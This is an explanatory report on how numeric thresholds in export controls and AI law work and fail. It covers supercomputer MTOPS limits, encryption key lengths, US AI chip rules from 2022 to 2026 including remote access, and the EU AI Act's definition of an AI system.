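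The limit was at first too high to cover ordinary computers. Before the advances of the 1990s, there were only a few supercomputers, rated in the low hundreds of MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The table shows how the limit changed for the third tier, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel.

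| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Who the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Buyers generally, before the tiers existed |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Buyers generally, before the tiers existed |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers (2,000 for military ones) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (6,500 for military ones from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
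| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

Officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold in a decade because computers below the new level were so widely sold that nobody could control them. The limit began as a proxy for military value and became an estimate of what the market would sell next. Slower computers still had military uses. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and in 1999 the White House told Congress that no speed was too low for significant military use, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

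Each increase therefore reduced control over machines with military uses. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's report justifying the August 2000 increase mentioned 22 of them.

Yet the old limits had covered many harmless sales. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for export to the third tier. Only 141 needed a licence, a requirement that GAO took as a sign of a possible military connection. The other 3,951, about 28 for each licensed computer, needed only advance notice to the government.

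### Apple's "supercomputer"

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a consumer desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. Its 400 MHz processor was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, and AMD's Athlon, a chip for ordinary PCs, was rated at 2,130. Both exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in the third tier.

Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Steve Jobs said the government had classified the G4 as a supercomputer and that Apple was "prohibited" from exporting it. Apple's advertising called it a weapon. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* explains that the law treated it as a product that could add to a country's military potential, not as a weapon. Exports were restricted but not completely banned. A civilian in China could buy a G4 if the seller notified the Commerce Department and no agency objected within ten days. Only a military buyer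 needed a licence from the start.

Still, a ten-day wait that hardly matters for a supercomputer is a serious obstacle to selling desktops. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that the rules barred Apple from marketing the G4 in more than 50 countries until they changed in January.

President Clinton had announced that change in July, a month before the launch. But a 1997 law delayed any increase in the notice threshold until six months after the president justified it in a report. Officials could raise the number, but not quickly enough to keep up with new processors. Motorola, which made the G4's processor, expected to nearly double the chip's rating by the following July.

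Officials could also raise the limit too early. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a forecast that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be widely available. The president's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was doing so. Some of the others had no plans to, because they saw little demand for such powerful machines. The forecast had come from the industry that wanted the limit raised, and the Commerce Department had not done its own formal study.

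### What MTOPS got wrong

Even an up-to-date limit would have sorted computers badly, because MTOPS was a poor measure of how useful they were. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that real performance could differ from a computer's MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

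The formula also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors had been designed to do quickly for video and sound. This could double a computer's apparent value for scientific work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula rated vector supercomputers too low by comparison, though these machines, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, mattered most to weapons designers.

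Clusters were a bigger problem because the licence requirement applied to each machine, so a buyer could import many computers below the limit and link them together. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the August 2000 limit was only 28,000. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country, and called the whole control system ineffective.

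Officials disagreed about how much clusters of linked computers weakened the limits on single machines. The State Department thought clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis found that linking computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, but that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Clusters also took more work to run, and some problems can't be split into parts for separate computers to solve. If the Defense Department was right, a limit on single machines still denied foreign weapons designers something useful, though much less than one would expect from the number.

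### The 2006 replacement

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which Wassenaar's members had adopted the previous December. It counts only additions and multiplications on long numbers (64 bits or more), the kind that scientific simulations need. It then multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others:

Adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

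The speeds are in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second, and the result is in "weighted teraflops". An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 GHz does two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion a second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. The new limit was 0.75, so a machine could contain about 480 of these processors without needing an export licence, but only about 46 of the vector processors in a Cray X1E.

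The formula corrected how processors were ranked but not how clusters were treated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that a cluster joined by an ordinary network has the rating of its fastest computer, however many computers it contains. The table applies that rule to 256 servers with four Opterons each and compares them with two Cray machines.

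| System | Processors | Rating (weighted teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers joined by Ethernet | 1,024 | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3, with a specially designed network | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 1,024 | 16.6 |

The first two systems have equally fast processors, yet the Cray's rating is 256 times higher. A better network makes the Cray more useful, but by far less than 256 times. The rule makes sense only as a judgement about what governments can control, because a licence officer can stop the sale of a Cray but not of 256 common servers. Regulators also took account of clusters that China had already built when they set the 0.75 limit.

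Like the MTOPS increases, the change removed controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that Commerce had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions since 2002, and that all but one would no longer need a licence. The officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over other limits. The formula also left out arithmetic on short numbers, which would later make up most of the work of AI chips, so the limits on those chips needed a different measure.

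### A length limit for encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. Trying every 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit kept the encryption weak so that intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. From 1997 companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

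In July 1998 EFF showed how weak 56-bit keys had become. It had built a machine for less than $250,000 to attack the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's 56-bit cipher. The machine tried roughly 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
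|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | More than 100 billion billion years |

Five months later, Wassenaar's members agreed to control encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, or longer than 64 bits for mass-market products. The general limit freed 56-bit encryption, which EFF had just broken, from control. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) reports that the United States and its technology industry had asked for shorter keys to be exempted.

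The American limits led software companies to make separate editions for domestic and foreign customers. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the domestic edition and 40-bit keys in the export edition. Lotus Notes, an email and office program, gave foreign customers 64-bit keys but encoded 24 of the bits so that the US government could read them. The government then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, instead of the 64 that anyone else would have to find.

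Many programs still supported weak "export-grade" encryption keys long after the rules behind them had ended. In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that made browsers and websites use these keys. It also worked on connections inside the United States, which the export limits had never covered.

### Bernstein's source code

The rules also covered source code, the text that programmers write. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence because putting the code online would let foreigners download it. He sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

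A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The court withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the suit in 2003, so it never produced a final appellate ruling on whether the old system was constitutional.

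The control on source code was also easy to avoid, because it did not cover printed books. In 1997 the makers of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into software.

### The 2000 relaxation

In January 2000 the United States largely stopped using key length to decide which mass-market encryption products companies could export. Companies could now sell "retail" products with keys of any length to buyers in most countries, including governments, after a one-time technical review. Whether a product counted as retail depended mainly on how it was sold and whether customers could easily change its encryption. Companies could also sell more specialised products to private buyers after a review, but they generally still needed a licence to sell them to foreign governments. Anyone could post publicly available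 source code online after sending the government a copy or the web address.

The European Union abolished its internal controls on encryption exports the same year. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that the Clinton administration later relaxed US rules for EU members and several other Western countries.

### Two ways for a number to fail

Faster processors undermined both limits. They pushed ordinary computers like the G4 over the MTOPS limit, which brought them under the rule. They also made encryption keys easier to find, so the encryption that companies could freely export no longer protected anyone from a determined attacker with a modest budget.

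Raising the limit worked better for computers than for encryption. A higher MTOPS limit freed desktops and still covered rare supercomputers, though it also freed some computers with military uses. With encryption, a key long enough to protect a foreign bank from criminals would probably also stop American intelligence agencies from reading the bank's messages. The 2000 rule therefore helped by basing controls on the kind of product and buyer instead of the length of the key.

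How badly the key limit failed depends on its purpose. If the aim was to keep foreign messages readable, a 40-bit limit worked wherever people used the exported software, and officials were willing to accept the harm to those people's security. But foreigners could also write strong encryption themselves, and those with the most to hide had the most reason to use it.

### What officials gained from a number

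The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a computer rating that was easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single figure for each machine. An exporter could usually calculate this rating, called adjusted peak performance, from the manufacturer's published specifications, and an official could check the result without running a test. Key length is even easier to check, and laws based on training compute are meant to provide the same kind of certainty.

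The alternatives to MTOPS were worse in some respects. GAO reported that counting processors would be simpler, but experts couldn't agree on what a processor was. A standard speed test would measure real performance, but the result changed with the operating system, and designers could build machines to get around the test. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, some defenders of MTOPS accepted that it was flawed but thought an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

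A number is also easy to amend in principle. Officials raised the main computer limit seven times between 1993 and 2002 without rewriting a definition. But they had to find every place where a number appeared, and in 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked a 500-MTOPS figure elsewhere in its regulations. The limit under the formula that replaced MTOPS has also needed updating. Wassenaar's members agreed to raise it again in 2015, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

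Some experts suggested a limit that would update automatically, under which the government would require a licence only for computers fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful. This would have exempted the G4 without any action by Congress or the president. But it would also have exempted older supercomputers as they dropped off the list, even if a weapons laboratory could still use them.

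## Why did limits on AI chips miss data-centre chips and catch gaming cards?

The United States added a separate limit in October 2022 for AI chips going to China because the 2006 computer formula did not count arithmetic on short numbers, which is most of what AI chips do. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, soon began selling a version there that fell just outside the limit. Officials rewrote the limit a year later. The new limit covered that chip and a graphics card for video games, but missed the next chip Nvidia made for China.

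The limits on AI chips had a mainly military purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

### How the A800 escaped the 2022 rule

A chip needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, only if it met two conditions:

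- **Processing:** its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Transfer rate:** it could exchange data with other chips, not counting its working memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so both give the same product. In the rule's example, either 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations would reach the limit.

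Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and transfers 600 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia's data sheet. Its processing score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. That is 4 per cent over the processing limit, and its transfer rate is exactly at the transfer limit, which suggests that officials based the limits on the A100.

Nvidia then made the A800 for China. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* gives it the same 312 trillion operations a second, but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own links. Its processing score was still 4,992, but it no longer met the second condition, so it needed no licence. Nvidia also made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

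The bureau counted the transfer rate because developers train a large model on many chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. But a slower link delays only the exchanges. If a chip spends 80 per cent of its time calculating and 20 per cent exchanging data, cutting the rate from 600 to 400 makes the exchanges take 50 per cent longer, but the whole job takes only 10 per cent longer. Programmers can reduce that delay by having the chip calculate while it waits for data.

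A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the rule had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### The 2023 formula

The new rule took effect in November 2023. It dropped the transfer-rate condition and used two measures:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

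Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The first is essentially the old processing score with a more precise definition. The 2022 wording was not entirely clear, even though the limit was a number. Exporters had sent in more than 100 questions by the time the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) held a public briefing, six days after announcing the rule. One company later pointed out that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations". In 2023, the bureau mistakenly told another commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, which the new text of the limit doesn't contain.

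The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. The rule requires a licence for data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 for processing and have a density of at least 5.92. The A100 scores 4,992 and measures about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. If a manufacturer cut the design into three equal parts, each would score 1,664 and have the same density, so the rule would still cover it. If the manufacturer cut the design into four, each part would score 1,248 and fall outside the rule, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

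The rule treats chips differently depending on whether they are "designed or marketed" for data centres. The table shows what a seller needs to export chips to China.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Data-centre chip | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Advance notice |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Nothing |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice | Nothing |
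| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice | Nothing |
| Any lower combination | | Nothing | Nothing |

Advance notice means telling the bureau about the sale and waiting up to 25 days to learn whether it objects. A seller can't use this route for military buyers.

### Why the H20 fell below the limit

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its total processing performance is therefore 2,368 (148 × 16), which is less than half the main limit and 32 points below the 2,400 at which a data-centre chip of its density would have needed advance notice.

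The H20 also avoids the density limits, because Nvidia built it on the large H100 design and left much of the chip switched off. Wccftech reports that 78 of the design's 144 processing blocks are active. The inactive blocks add nothing to the score but still count towards the area, which is about 814 square millimetres. The density is therefore 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold that would have required notice.

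| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Nothing | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 1.0 | Nothing | Advance notice |

The H20 is poor for training large models, since a developer would need about two to match the processing power of one A100. But it's good for running models after training. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory, is twice the A100's, and neither rule counted it.

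Memory bandwidth matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip generally has to read the whole model from memory for each one. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read that much memory, but less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token, which is about two operations per parameter. The H20 can therefore write at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. The fastest A100 has slower memory and can write at most about 29.

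The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each time the chip reads the model from memory, it can use that data for all of them. On these simplified figures, the A100 overtakes the H20 at about 70 simultaneous requests.

The H20 also has faster links than the A800, at 900 gigabytes a second against 400, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. Even the 2022 rule would have allowed the faster links, because the H20's processing score is far below 4,800. In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not memory packaged with a processor, as it is in the H20.

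### Why a gaming card rose above it

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for desktop computers. The page *RTX 4090* on the computing rental site Vast.ai lists it at 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285. That is more than the A100's, because drawing realistic game scenes and sharpening images use arithmetic similar to AI's.

The 2022 rule didn't cover the card because the card has no fast links to other chips. It exchanges data through an ordinary computer slot at about 64 gigabytes a second, roughly a tenth of the old limit. The transfer-rate condition that exempted the A800 had also exempted gaming cards, so when the bureau deleted it to cover the A800, the rule wrongly covered gaming cards like this one too.

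The bureau partly expected this. It exempted non-data-centre chips scoring below 4,800 so that the rule wouldn't cover more consumer products as they improved, and it gave the more powerful ones the advance-notice route. The trade law page *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes that route as a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips". So TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* overstates the rule by calling the RTX 4090 banned in China, though prices there did rise sharply.

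Nvidia then released the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores, which lowered the score to roughly 4,700. Because the card is for gamers, Nvidia can export it at that score without giving notice. Chinese players lost a little performance, a much smaller inconvenience than the ten-day wait that Apple's customers faced in 1999.

Whether covering the RTX 4090 was a mistake depends on how buyers use it. TweakTown reports that some Chinese companies took the cards apart and turned them into AI accelerators. That use gives regulators some reason to cover the card under a rule meant to limit military AI, even if most owners only play games on it. However, the RTX 4090 is less suited to large models than the A100 because it has only 24 gigabytes of memory and slow links.

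Whether a chip counts as a gaming chip or a data-centre chip also depends on how the company sells it. Nvidia used the same AD102 design in the RTX 4090 and in the L20, a data-centre product for China. The RTX 4090D has a performance density of nearly 8, so it would have needed a licence if it had been a data-centre product.

### The H20 and H200 in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 without changing the formula, by sending Nvidia a letter. The letter required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The 2023 formula included neither feature. The requirement applied immediately, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government had to write separately to Nvidia's competitors.

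In July the US government reversed course and promised licences for H20 sales to China, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from them. In December he announced he would allow H200 exports in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

The H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, which the rules don't count. The H200's score is therefore based on half that figure, 989.5 trillion.

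The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept the 4,800 limit. However, officials now consider licence applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The government was at last counting memory bandwidth, although it set the threshold high enough for the H200 to qualify for case-by-case review.

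The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Earlier limits applied to each chip separately, so a buyer could make up for weak chips by ordering more of them. The seller must also have the chips independently tested, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

Officials can change a licensing policy more quickly than a definition, and they can approve a harmless buyer while refusing a dangerous one. But a company can no longer tell from a chip's specifications whether it may sell it. The H20 did not change, yet officials went from allowing its sale to prohibiting it and back within about three months.

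### Renting chips instead of buying them

All these rules had a larger gap. They restricted sending chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, without anyone exporting them to China.

The bureau created the gap itself, long before AI chips mattered. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau reasoned that a remote user receives only the results of a calculation. That made sense when the concern was a foreign government taking a machine apart or using it for years, but less so if the concern is the calculation itself.

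A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it was "also concerned" and asked for more comments. It did require licences for chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, because some had been buying through foreign subsidiaries. The requirement covered a Chinese firm's own data centre in Malaysia but not a Malaysian firm's data centre with Chinese customers.

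The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but the government announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). That left doubt about whether the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. On 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed that it did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

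The rule on rented access took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing is significant if its combined total processing performance is more than 12 million, in one data centre or in several that operate as a unit.

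The rule still restricts exporting or transferring chips, not renting them out as such, but it now takes account of who will use them remotely. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows, are exempt.

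A data centre reaches the threshold of 12 million with 758 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, each with about the same processing score as an H200, so the threshold would have covered its cluster, which would come to 32 million. But the threshold measures how much computing a customer can use at one time, not in total. DeepSeek's training took about eight weeks, and 757 similar chips could have done the same work in about five months without crossing the threshold. A developer might also rent from several unconnected data centres, though splitting one training run between them would be slow.

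The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. This requirement covers many buyers with no Chinese customers. American-owned buyers can qualify for an exclusion, so it mainly affects local and other foreign companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, did not write the rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable".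 Data centres have good reason to contest those claims, because they had relied on the bureau's published advice for 17 years.

Congress could settle the question by giving the bureau explicit power over remote access. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would do that.

### Did the limits slow Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have given some of the best evidence that the limits hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Companies that want a rule relaxed have a reason to exaggerate the damage. But in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres outside China. They would have had less reason to do this if they could get equally good chips at home.

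Critics of the controls point to DeepSeek's V3, which was competitive with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek's engineers had written their software to get around the H800's slow links. This is good evidence that the 2022 transfer-rate limit did little, but much weaker evidence against chip limits in general, because the H800 had nearly all the H100's processing power and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until late 2023.

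Chinese developers could buy the A800 and H800 for the first year of the limits and the H20 for most of the time since, and they could rent access to better chips until November 2026. Most of their progress therefore came under rules with large gaps, and nobody has yet seen how they would do under rules without those gaps.

Some commenters on the 2022 rule expected Chinese manufacturers to replace American companies, and one wrote that the rule had already given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this risk. Another commenter argued that the pressure on China would grow as foreign chips pulled further ahead of Chinese ones. Both can happen, since a shortage that slows AI developers this year also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and more money to develop the next generation of chips.

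None of this measures the military effect, which was the purpose of the rule. One commenter cited research that China's weapons mostly use older chips made in China. The bureau replied that the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, need advanced chips, as do the supercomputers used to design them. Even so, the armed forces may need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of chatbot users, so a limit that slows commercial developers might not delay a weapons laboratory.

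## Which systems count as "artificial intelligence" in law?

Officials who limited chip exports did not have to define artificial intelligence because they could count a chip's operations instead. Laws that regulate AI systems directly usually define the term, but legislators have struggled to distinguish AI from other software.

New York City was one of the first governments to try to define these systems in law. In December 2017 its council voted to create a task force on "automated decision systems", which Local Law 49 of 2018 defined as computerised algorithms, including machine learning and other data processing, that make decisions or help people make them. Task force members pointed out that this might include "calculators and advanced Excel spreadsheets", according to an April 2019 news story reposted by marlonbwise (2019). The city official in charge told the council that the task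 force didn't know which systems the city used and had no plans to list them. Members were still struggling to settle on a definition at a public forum later that month, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a New York privacy group.

The broad definition should have done little harm. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) could only make recommendations, so no agency would have got into trouble for using a spreadsheet. The task force was also supposed to recommend which systems deserved closer scrutiny, so narrowing the range of systems was part of its job. One member, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, publicly denied that the definition was the obstacle, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Some members blamed the city's reluctance to provide a list of systems. That explanation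 seems more convincing, because it is hard to draw a line between a spreadsheet and a risk score without seeing examples of either.

### From a list of techniques to a test of inference

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by technique. Software counted as AI if it could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by humans, and if its developers had used a technique from an annex with three groups:

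- Machine learning.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts supply.
- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The third group drew the most ridicule. Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, pointed out that any program that calculated an average would be AI, because averaging is a statistical procedure. The Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) argued that the definition covered most software. The definition was also slightly too narrow, because the word "software" left out AI built entirely in hardware.

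Most of the proposed duties applied only to systems whose uses the proposal classed as high-risk, so Glauner went too far in concluding that every company using software would face unforeseeable risks. But a program that averaged applicants' marks to decide university admissions could have counted as both AI and high-risk.

The EU's two legislative bodies wanted different changes to the AI Act's definition of AI. In *Next steps for the EU's AI Act*, the Finnish research institute HIIT said the Parliament's definition could include almost any system "operating with a level of autonomy". HIIT preferred the version from the Council, which represents the member states. That version kept machine learning and logic-based approaches but dropped the long list of techniques, some of which might become obsolete.

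The final definition, in Article 3(1), closely follows one that the OECD adopted in 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments.

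Most of this wording excludes very little. All software runs on machines, and adaptation is optional. A program can be autonomous even if a person types in every input, as long as it produces the output by itself. Whether a system is covered therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers". Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) warned that even this word could cover nearly all software, though it said the Act's preamble helped somewhat. In the final text, recital 12 says that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". It adds that inference goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

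### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The definition took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission released draft guidelines on its meaning four days later and formally adopted them in July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. The guidelines describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition.

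| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | A model that speeds up a physics-based weather forecast |
| Basic data processing | Ordinary spreadsheets, database searches, sales dashboards |
| Classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly) | A traditional chess program |
| Simple prediction | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's |

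Some of the reasons for these exclusions are odd. The guidelines treat long-established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing. They also exclude machine learning systems if a basic statistical rule could perform as well. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called the first reason "bizarre" and said that a technique's age should be irrelevant.

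The council is right, at least if the law is meant to protect people from bad decisions. Under the guidelines, the formula behind Britain's 2020 exam grades would be more likely to go unregulated because its statistical methods are old.

### Four programs under the definition

| Program | 2021 proposal | Final definition, as the guidelines read it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score from a logistic regression | AI | Disputed |
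| Hand-written rules | AI if they form an expert system | Not AI, unless they form an expert system |
| Traditional chess engine | AI | Not AI |
| Language model | AI | AI |

Many lenders calculate credit scores with logistic regression, which turns facts about an applicant into a probability of default. A computer chooses the weights in the formula by fitting them to past loans. Suppose it arrives at these:

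Score = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments + 2 × share of credit limit used

Probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

An applicant with two missed payments who has used 70 per cent of the limit scores 0, which means a 50 per cent chance of default. Someone with no missed payments who has used 10 per cent of the limit scores −2.8, which means about a 6 per cent chance.

The computer learned the weights from data, so this looks like machine learning. But the guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression" in the passage that excludes optimisation systems. ICCL argues that this exclusion applies only when someone uses regression to make other calculations more efficient, not to make decisions about people. ICCL's reading is better, because the passage's own examples are about weather forecasts and satellite bandwidth, and the guidelines elsewhere apply the term "basic data processing" only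 to systems that involve no learning at any stage. Still, a lender that wants to avoid the Act could quote the mention of regression to argue that its system is excluded. This matters because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

If a loan officer instead chooses the same three numbers from experience, every applicant gets the same score as before, but the program is probably not AI under the definition because people alone have defined the rules. The definition depends on where the numbers came from, which makes no difference to an applicant who is refused a loan.

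*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) concludes that the Act leaves out traditional rule-based systems even if they are complex and their use is high-risk, with a possible exception for expert systems. It also notes the contrary view that the Act should apply to complex rule-based systems because they can be just as opaque.

The exception is hard to apply. A benefits program that refuses everyone above a certain income only executes a rule. If officials instead enter 500 rules and the program works out which to combine, it looks like an expert system, although people wrote every rule in both cases. The guidelines call early medical diagnosis programs a prominent example of AI, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

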